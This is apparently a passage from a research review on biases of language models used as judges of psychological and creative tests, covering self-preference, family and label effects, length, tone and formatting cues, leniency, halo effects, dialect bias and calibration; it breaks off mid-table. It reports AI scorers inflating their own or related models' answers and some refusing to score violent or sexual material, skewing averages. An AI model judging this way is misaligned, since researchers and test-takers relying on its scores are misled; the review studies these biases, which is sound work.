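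Gold judgements are rarely available for psychological tests, but if several models score one another's answers, the other scorers' ratings can partly replace them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 plot elements for a story from a list of 200, and repeat the task 30 times. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since replaced by newer models. Each model then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one.

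Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other scorers also ranked its selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for each scorer's severity and the quality of each model's selections, average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two scorers that had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. But when they let self-preference differ between scorers, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points, so some models probably favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

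### Questions that the scorer itself fails

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for scorers that cannot judge the task. They used pairwise comparisons in which the scorer's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model, and recorded how likely the scorer was to choose its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with one from a different model that had also lost to the reference, and asked again:

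self-preference = P(scorer picks its own inferior answer) − P(scorer picks another model's inferior answer)

Self-preference can be measured as the probability that a model chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one, minus the probability that it chooses another model's wrong answer over a correct one. If the scorer is guessing, both probabilities are about 50% and the difference is about 0. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own wrong solutions with an average probability of 28.3% and other models' wrong solutions with 30.4%, so the comparison showed no self-preference, although the first figure alone would have suggested it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers at 65.4% and other models' at 42.1%, a self-preference of 23.3 percentage points.

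The researchers applied this control to 37,448 comparisons from earlier experiments, with 16 models and nine datasets. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and they attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the scorers' uncertainty. The effect reversed in one well-known experiment, where GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles 49% of the time and other models' inferior summaries 67% of the time. Most of the scorers were Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, all since replaced.

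Two answers that lose to the same reference may differ in quality. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with replacements that contained the same wrong answer as the scorer's own response, and found similar results.

### Rubrics that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even where the rubric left no room for opinion. Twelve models wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and then judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 checks. Running the programs gave the correct verdicts. The researchers did the same with IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as "no commas". Their measure is a ratio:

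self-preference ratio = share of its own failed items that the scorer marks as passed / share of unrelated models' failed items that it marks as passed

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. "Unrelated" excludes models from the scorer's own family. The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, where a majority vote of five models replaced the program. These are the ratios for six of the twelve scorers, with 95% confidence intervals:

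| Scorer | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
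| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |

Ratios grow easily when errors are rare, which may partly explain why GPT-5 looks extremely biased on LiveCodeBench, where it judged 97% of the checks correctly. For example, a scorer that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would have a ratio of 20. On IFEval, only the results for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B are statistically clear.

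A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot than a weak model's. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve scorers misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with usable data, so general difficulty explains only part of the effect. But the grouping can't rule out mistakes that GPT-5 in particular tends to miss. If a model misreads a task when writing a program, it may misread it again when checking the program, and so pass its own mistake while catching different mistakes in other models' programs. A scorer that misunderstands a Strange Story could inflate its own score in the same way, and hiding the author's name would not prevent this.

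### How far the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the finding that uncertainty explains 90% of self-preference and the ratio of 20 comes from how the two studies express their results. On a set of programming problems, Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B chose its own failed programs with probability 25.8% and other models' failed programs with probability 15.5%. By their calculation, the control removes 60% of the measured self-preference. Expressed as a ratio, the same result means that the model was 1.66 times as likely to choose its own failed programs as those of other models.

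The overall figure of 89.6% corresponds to a ratio of about 1.1 (1/0.896), which is within the range of the IFEval ratios for the twelve scorers (0.98 to 1.47). Both studies therefore find a modest average effect on most tasks. The outliers are the two OpenAI models on LiveCodeBench.

Differences in the models tested may explain some of the remaining gap. The control answers in Roytburg and colleagues' study could come from models in the scorer's own family, so the control would hide any preference for that family. Their larger scorers also tended to show more self-preference. On MMLU, the difference left after the control rose from 2.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5 3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5 72B. Pombal and colleagues tested more capable models than these. Their closest equivalent to the control compares GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HealthBench items that both failed. GPT-5's ratio was still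 1.46, compared with 1.52 when each model's failures were counted separately.

Some models also prefer other models' answers to their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked 20 models to choose between answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer twice. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, which is how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when other models had written both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them.

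Subtracting the baseline does not fully remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The designated answer has no particular style, so a model that prefers long answers and writes long answers would exceed the baseline even if authorship played no part. Still, the results suggest that self-preference is not a fixed property of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored its own programs too highly on LiveCodeBench but tended to reject its own answers here.

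On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison than in direct scoring or item-by-item rubrics. This is somewhat reassuring for psychological tests that use direct scoring or rubrics. But on HealthBench, items about communication were more vulnerable to self-preference than items about accuracy, and many psychological rubrics resemble the communication items.

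### Familiar text, self-recognition and related models

Chae and colleagues describe two proposed causes of self-preference. According to Wataoka and colleagues, scorers favour text that is familiar to them, which researchers measure by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A token is a word or part of a word. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing likely tokens. Panickssery and colleagues suggest instead that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They found that models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more.

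Pombal and colleagues tested both ideas with nine open models. Familiarity does not seem to be the whole explanation, because self-preference remained on LiveCodeBench among texts of similar perplexity. In the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48. It was 1.03 on HealthBench, where most of these models had already shown little self-preference. The ratio varied more clearly with self-recognition. On LiveCodeBench, it was 1.88 for programs the scorer identified as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it did not recognise. This does not prove that recognition causes the bias, since a model may attribute a program to itself because the program looks correct.

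The experiment with plot elements separates authorship from writing style, because all the models chose from the same ready-made sentences. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection in 51% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. On average, the models did not favour their own selections, which suggests that self-preference depends more on wording than on the choice of plot elements. However, the scorers may simply not have detected the pattern that the classifier found.

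If style or shared blind spots cause the bias, it should extend to related models, and there is evidence that it does. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to pass an incorrect program by GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, as one by an unrelated model. When GPT-oss-120B scored GPT-5's incorrect programs, the ratio was 8.95, which is higher than its ratio for its own.

Models from different companies can also be related, because developers often train a new model on an existing model's output, and the new model may pick up the older one's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that scorers favour models trained on data from the scorer itself, from a model that shares its ancestry or from another model in its family. They consider this bias harder to detect than previously known ones. A researcher who avoids scorers from the respondent's own family may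 therefore still choose a related one, especially if the developers have not disclosed their training data.

### Labels that name the author

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed the scorers each selection with the label "your own selection" or "another language model". Half the labels were false. For each scorer, they paired 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models, matching selections that the scorer had rated almost equally when the author was hidden.

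Labelling a selection "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. All ten models gave higher scores under the first label, but not in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's, and six models did both.

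The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals. The label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 points. This matters for any study in which a model scores its own reply within the same conversation, because the conversation's format then acts as a label. Sending the reply to the scorer in a new conversation, without a name, removes this cue.

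Model names can also make a scorer appear to favour its own answers. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down, although both may have been responding to the models' reputations.

### Creativity tests scored by people and models

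Two studies had people and models score the same human-written and machine-written answers. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) used the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test in which people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Eighty-one psychology students and ChatGPT-4o, in 81 separate chats, suggested a total of 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork.

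Two trained people, who did not know the source of the ideas, scored them for originality from 1 to 5. So did ChatGPT-4o and two models fine-tuned on human scores. One of these, OCSAI, is based on OpenAI's GPT-3. The other, CLAUS, is based on XLM-RoBERTa, the small model that Goecke and colleagues used for their classroom question. For each scorer, the researchers divided the students into a more original and a less original half:

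| Average originality score | Trained people | ChatGPT-4o | OCSAI | CLAUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o's ideas | 1.99 | 3.49 | 2.87 | 3.31 |
| More original half of students | 2.11 | 3.07 | 2.70 | 3.09 |
| Less original half of students | 1.96 | 2.37 | 2.62 | 2.96 |

The human raters scored ChatGPT-4o's ideas below those of the more original students, but all three automatic scorers ranked ChatGPT-4o's ideas first. Domanti and colleagues call this self-preference, but that can't explain CLAUS's scores, because CLAUS did not write any of the ideas and is not based on an OpenAI model. All three scorers may instead have given higher scores for something about the way ChatGPT-4o writes, most likely elaboration, since the preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the amount of detail in each idea. Earlier results are mixed, though. In a study by Arora and colleagues, which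 Domanti and colleagues review, OCSAI still rated machine-written ideas as more original than human ideas after the researchers had reduced each machine-written idea to its core.

The human scores are also an imperfect standard. The two raters gave 94% of the ideas a 2, so they barely distinguished between most of them.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories by people with 100 by five language models. Human readers and a model scorer rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without being told who or what had written them. The readers found little difference between the two groups, giving the machine-written stories significantly higher scores only on authenticity and elaboration. The model scorer gave the machine-written stories significantly higher scores on all eleven qualities,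 and it gave every machine-written story a 5 on six of them, including originality and creativity.

Tutone and colleagues describe this as a strong bias, but its size varies across the qualities rated. Averaged over all eleven, the model scorer rated the machine-written stories 0.40 points higher than the human ones, while the readers rated them 0.14 points higher. For novelty, the gaps were 0.70 and 0.15. For overall creativity, they were almost identical, at 0.10 and 0.11, but the scorer had given the human stories an average of 4.90, which left almost no room for a larger gap. The scorer also gave higher ratings to stories with lower perplexity, even for novelty and originality, which fits the familiarity explanation.

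Because five different models wrote the stories, the result shows a preference for machine-written prose in general, not for the scorer's own. This is a serious problem for studies that compare language models with people. If a model scores both groups, its preference may make the models appear more creative or perceptive than the people, even if the scorer and the models it scores come from different companies.

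### Four scorers that rated their own stories

In the picture-story study by Dzega and colleagues, the four scorers were also respondents. GPT-5 came first with 6.7 out of 7, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 6.2, GPT-4.1 5.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5.6. The two families that supplied the scorers ranked highest, with averages of 6.1 for the six OpenAI models and 5.9 for the three Claude models, compared with 5.8 for Google's Gemini models and 5.3 for Meta's Llama models. Self-preference would produce this ranking, but so would better stories from these two families.

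The lower scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do not rule out self-preference, because each published score is an average over four scorers. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given its own stories 6.5 and the other three scorers had given them 5.3, the published score would still be 5.6. Averaging also limits how much a scorer can raise its own published score. GPT-5 would have needed to add 0.8 points to its ratings of its own stories to create its lead of 0.2 over GPT-5 mini, which came second.

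GPT-5's stories scored 6.7 on a scale that stops at 7. Even if GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both gave them a perfect 7, the two Claude scorers must have given them at least about 6.4 on average. So the Claude scorers also rated these stories highly, though 6.4 may have been an ordinary score from them if they were lenient with everyone.

A table of each scorer's ratings for each respondent would settle much of this. In the following invented example, every scorer gives its own stories 0.4 points more than the other scorers do:

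| Scorer | GPT-5's stories | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stories | GPT-4.1's stories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.6 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Average | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

The bottom row matches the published scores exactly. It would look the same if all four scorers had agreed on every respondent, so the published averages cannot show whether the models favour their own answers.

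Each scorer rated every story, so the study's data should contain the real table. The 378 stories by Gemini and Llama models would be especially useful, because none of the scorers belongs to those families. They would show how lenient each scorer is when it has no obvious stake in the result. For GPT-5, the calculation would be:

self-preference = (GPT-5's average for its own stories − the Claude scorers' average for the same stories) − (GPT-5's average for the Gemini and Llama stories − the Claude scorers' average for the same stories)

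Replacing GPT-5's own stories with those of GPT-5 mini or o4-mini would test for a preference for the family.

Pombal and colleagues published a similar table for HealthBench. After correcting for each scorer's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also overrated GPT-5's answers, by 1.9 points, so not all of GPT-5's overrating came from favouring its own answers.

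If GPT-5 rated its own picture stories higher than the Claude scorers did, even the full table would not show why. Either side could be wrong, and GPT-5 might also be better at recognising real strengths in the stories. We would need human ratings of some of the same stories to decide.

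## What else about an answer changes the score it gets?

An answer's length, tone and layout can change its score even when they aren't evidence of the trait being tested. Researchers measure this bias by changing one feature of an answer, keeping its content the same and having the scorer judge both versions. If a plain explanation of Helen's white lie earns 2 points and an angry version of the same explanation earns 1, the tone probably lowered the score.

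It is only probably responsible because scorers also change their judgements by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every unchanged prompt twice and subtracted the chance reversals:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repetition

The cue is whatever the researchers added or altered. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, changed 10% of its verdicts when told that most people preferred the worse of two answers. It changed 4% when given the same prompt again, so the cue led to 6 more changes per 100 verdicts than repetition alone.

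*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts only the verdicts that were correct before the cue and wrong after it. This separates bias from ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a wrong calculation, but still includes verdicts that changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, changed 384 of its correct verdicts (10.2%) to wrong ones. It also changed 291 from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

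### Which cues can reach a psychological test?

Both studies used pairwise comparison. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs in which one answer was known to be better and ran the same tests on two models from 2024 and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts and how each cue could affect the score when a model scores one answer at a time.

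| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 models | Route to a single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | The answer itself |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | The answer itself |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | The answer itself |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | The answer itself |
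| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | The answer itself |
| Swapped order | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | None |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | Only if the prompt reports other opinions |
| Names of a strong and a weak model | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | Only if the prompt names the respondent |
| Note about one assistant's favourite food | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | Only if the prompt describes the respondent |

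Position bias, the best known of these effects, has almost disappeared from the newer models, and it can't occur when a scorer reads only one answer. Order could matter if a scorer reads several replies in one prompt, as in *InCharacter*'s expert rating. Researchers can avoid most of the other cues in the lower half of the table by leaving them out of the prompt. This is worth doing even though the effects are small, because other tasks may be more sensitive. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points.

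The cues in the upper half are part of the answer, so they can appear in answers to a psychological test, and newer models are not generally less sensitive to them. The size of their effects under direct scoring is uncertain. Tripathi and colleagues found fewer reversals when models scored answers separately, but a count of reversals can miss smaller changes. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In the tests of tone, citations, order and majority claims, the typical model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. Such a shift doesn't change which of two answers the model chooses, but it could change a rating on a seven-point scale.

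### When is an effect of length or tone an error?

A longer answer often contains more of what the rubric asks for. On the TEDS sheet, the child who earned the second point needed extra words to explain how the woman would make the buyer take a kitten. A correlation between length and score is therefore not evidence of bias. The scorer makes an error if it raises the score for extra words that only repeat the content, or if it gives the same score after someone deletes the part that earned the point.

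In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested how length and completeness affect the verdicts of five models from 2024 and 2025, all since replaced. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so the right verdict was a tie. The Llama and Gemini models chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five models chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases.

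The 2026 models err in the opposite direction. They chose the better answer 10 to 19 percentage points less often when it was padded, although they were instructed to ignore length. Penalizing padding may be reasonable in a chatbot contest, where readers want concise answers. On a Strange Story, however, a rambling explanation that mentions the white lie still deserves 2 points, so a lower score would also be an error.

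Some rubrics reward elaboration. Kurry and colleagues had their scorers rate stories for both elaboration and originality, and extra detail should raise the first rating but not necessarily the second. Specific detail can also mislead scorers. When Zhou and colleagues added figures and technical terms to the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 45.5% of its correct verdicts, and Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned for judging, lost 75.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 1.7%, and o4-mini, also since replaced, lost 5.6%. This bias seems to affect mainly older and specialised scorers. Length had a larger effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, at 11.2% and 30.5%.

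Tone had the largest effect on most of the 2026 models. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the emotional version replaced the better answer, the 2026 models chose that answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often. When an emotional version replaced the worse answer, their choices changed by only 1 to 4 points, because they had already rejected that answer nearly every time. Zhou and colleagues found little sensitivity to tone in strong models (5.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) because they added the emotion to the worse answer, where a bias against emotional wording cannot cause a wrong verdict.

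The effect of 55 to 77 points probably overstates the bias. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer. An angry or fearful rewrite may have made that answer less clear, which would justify the change in the scorer's choice. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only rewrites of equal clarity could separate the effect of tone from that of clarity.

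Some psychological tests require the rater to consider tone. One SCORS-G dimension covers the emotional tone of a story's portrayal of people, and a respondent who calls a housemate's surprise repainting "lovely" gives evidence of agreeableness. But the rubric for the Strange Stories covers only the explanation, so a correct answer in an irritated tone should get full marks.

Layout is seldom evidence of a trait, yet four of Soumik's five models strongly preferred answers with headings, bold type or lists to plain prose with the same content, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Chatbots often format their answers and people taking a test rarely do, so this preference could raise chatbots' scores relative to people's.

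Fluency could have a similar effect. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had Llama 3.1 and GPT-oss models score three large collections of essays. The models scored all three more harshly than human raters did, especially on grammar and conventions. Language errors are supposed to count in essay scoring, but a scorer might also give a lower rating to a perceptive answer in clumsy English on a test of social understanding, where they are not supposed to count. Kucia and colleagues needed many more essays to detect a bias in the scores for content and organisation than in those for grammar, which suggests that the models' strictness about language did not fully carry over to how they scored ideas.

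### Lenient and harsh scorers

Direct scoring can also go wrong because the scorer has to decide how good an answer must be to earn a 4 or a 5. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on this judgement. It used 1,000 requests for mental-health support, each with one human reply and nine replies from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four models rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, or 70,000 ratings per scorer. The experts did not know who or what had written each reply. The four models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced. For each model, the analysis left out the replies it had written itself.

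The table shows the ranges across the four scorers. The last column gives the lowest and highest of the experts' average scores for the nine responding models.

| Attribute | Scorer minus experts | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Experts' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance (cognitive) | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | 3.07–4.51 |
| Informativeness (cognitive) | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 | 3.32–4.76 |
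| Relevance (cognitive) | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 | 4.08–4.89 |
| Safety (cognitive) | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | 4.46–4.96 |
| Empathy (affective) | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | 3.62–4.60 |
| Helpfulness (affective) | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.73–0.90 | 0.39–0.74 | 3.20–4.72 |
| Understanding (affective) | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.36–0.87 | 0.18–0.81 | 4.07–4.89 |

The models gave higher scores than the experts on nearly every attribute. The gap was largest for empathy, where GPT-4o's average was 4.78 and the experts' was 3.96. Averaged across attributes and models, scores were 0.51 points too high for the affective attributes and 0.27 points too high for the cognitive ones.

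Badawi and colleagues also conclude that the scorers are more reliable on cognitive attributes than on affective ones, but this holds only for guidance and informativeness, not for the cognitive group as a whole. The average consistency ICC is 0.68 for the four cognitive attributes and 0.80 for the three affective ones, because safety and relevance lower the cognitive average. The researchers suggest that these two require expertise that the models lack. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the replies were safe and relevant, and an ICC tends to be low when replies differ little. The experts' safety averages span only half a point. The reasons to doubt the affective ratings are their inflated scores and the uncertainty of their ICCs. GPT-4o's consistency ICC for empathy was 0.84, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

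These ICCs describe averages over 1,000 conversations and give little information about a single reply. On informativeness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average was only 0.10 points below the experts', but its mean squared error was 0.83, or a typical gap of about 0.9 points. Some of that error may come from the experts, who spent five to ten minutes on each conversation. With 70 ratings to give, they had four to nine seconds for each, including the time to read the replies.

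Models differ in how generously they score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven were harsher than the human graders. The models' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points. All twelve models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal these differences. On four sets of English essays, the standard deviation of average scores across eleven of the models was 8 to 15 times that across trained raters.

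The mental-health scorers rated mostly machine-written replies, while the essay scorers rated students' writing. The contrast is consistent with the preference for machine-written prose that Tutone and colleagues observed, but the models, rubrics and subjects also differed. Researchers cannot assume that a scorer that is harsh on essays will also be harsh on picture stories.

### Narrow scales and overlapping traits

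A scorer may also use too little of the scale, as two of the scorers in Chae and colleagues' study did. This hides differences between respondents and makes weak answers look better and strong ones worse. In Sunkavalli's study, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays an average of 62 points higher than the human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower.

Part of that pattern would appear with any second rater. The essays with the lowest human scores include some that a grader marked too low by chance, and another rater will tend to score those higher. To remove this effect, Sunkavalli used English essays with two independent human scores, grouped them by the first score and compared the models' scores with the second. The compression remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. The compression is therefore real on some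 tests, but the figures from the Brazilian essays are too high.

Many psychological rubrics ask for several ratings of one answer. If a good overall impression raises all of them, a respondent's profile will look flatter than it should. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It is hard to measure because a person who writes well in one respect often writes well in others. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each rating from the quality of the essay, the severity of the scorer and the difficulty of the trait. Without a halo effect, the differences between the actual and predicted ratings should be roughly unrelated across traits. If essays that score higher than predicted on content also tend to score higher than predicted on grammar, the scorer may have let one impression influence both ratings.

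On two sets of English essays, the models' median correlations between these differences were 0.19 and 0.37. The trained human raters' correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second, so the models showed no more carry-over than people. Sunkavalli had reached a less favourable result when comparing models and people on different exams. In a separate test with six inexpensive models, asking for each rating in a new prompt lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, so the shared prompt seems to cause part of the effect.

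Dzega and colleagues had their scorers rate each picture story on all eight SCORS-G dimensions in one prompt. The average ratings differed between dimensions, but good storytelling could still have raised a story's ratings for self-esteem or moral commitment. Rating each dimension in a separate prompt for a few dozen stories would show how much the shared prompt contributed to any such effect.

### Answers that receive no score

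Some answers never receive a score. Dzega and colleagues dropped two example stories, about intimacy and possible violence, that some models had refused. The footnote that should name those models contains only a placeholder. Newer models also refuse some material. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, up to 2% of a model's replies contained no verdict, mostly for role-play with sexual content. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused these items, and Gemini 3.8 Flash returned empty replies.

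Such losses are not random, so they can bias a respondent's average. Suppose a model writes 63 stories, six of them violent. If all were scored, the six would average 3.0 for the management of aggression and the other 57 would average 5.2, for a correct overall average of 4.99. If the scorer refuses to score the six violent stories, the reported average is 5.20. The difference is as large as GPT-5's overall lead over GPT-5 mini in the picture-story study. A respondent that writes more violent stories would gain more from the refusals, and readers could not tell this from the published average.

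Refusals can also distort an average over several scorers. If the harshest of four scorers refuses a story, the average of the other three will be too high, even if each judged the story correctly. Reporting the number of missing scores by respondent and by scorer would let readers judge how serious the problem is.

### Dialect, language and social group

The most relevant evidence on dialect comes from ratings of personal traits. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English and Standard American English versions that paid workers had written to express the same intent. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, all since replaced, rated each tweet's content from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. They rated the African American English versions lower for intelligence, politeness and articulation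 and higher for aggression. These differences appeared even when the models rated each tweet alone, which is how answers to most psychological tests are scored, and they grew when the models saw both versions together or the dialect was named. Such a bias would put human test-takers at a disadvantage against language models, which usually answer in standard English.

Part of the difference in politeness may be real if the workers softened the tweets while rewriting them, but that explanation is less convincing for the difference in intelligence. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models gave the two dialect versions different sentiment labels (positive or negative) in 15% to 53% of pairs. These percentages measure inconsistency but don't show which dialect received more negative labels.

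Evidence on whether explicit group labels affect scores is mixed. In a demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT scored a third-grade essay higher when the prompt described the student as White rather than Black, but a single comparison could reflect the usual variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues found a larger number of changed verdicts when they began the better answer with a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black". Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 10.3% of its correct verdicts after statements about gender and 12.7% after statements about race. For o4-mini, the figures were 18.9% and 25.5%. But these figures include chance reversals, and an irrelevant statement about identity makes an answer slightly odd whatever group it names.

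Lukassen and colleagues added notes saying that one assistant was, for example, Black, female, Muslim or a refugee, and used a note saying "software engineer" as a neutral control. In the 2026 models, the excess was 0 to 2 verdicts per 100 for the identity notes and −1 to 2 for the neutral one. The researchers warn that this null result does not show that the models treat the groups fairly, because identity usually appears through names, dialect or subject matter.

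In Lyu and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned scorer was also no harsher than the human raters on people with brain injury. Comparisons between languages are harder to interpret because Sunkavalli's Portuguese and English essays came from different exams and were scored with different rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest scorer in that study on the Portuguese essays, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest on the English ones.

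## Can a small human-scored sample correct the scores?

A researcher who cannot remove a scorer's biases can still measure their combined effect and correct for it. This requires a calibration sample, a set of answers that both the scorer and human raters have scored. The correction applies to summary figures, such as the share of stories that a respondent understood or its average rating for empathy, but does not improve any individual score.

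### The bias in a raw pass rate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about Strange Stories, and 500 of its answers deserve to pass. The scorer has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it correctly passes 450 of the 500 good answers and correctly fails 350 of the 500 bad ones. It also passes the other 150 bad answers, which gives a raw pass rate of 60% instead of 50%. In general:

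p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Here p is the raw rate, θ the true rate, q1 the sensitivity and q0 the specificity. With the same scorer, the error changes with the true rate:

| True pass rate | Raw pass rate | Error |
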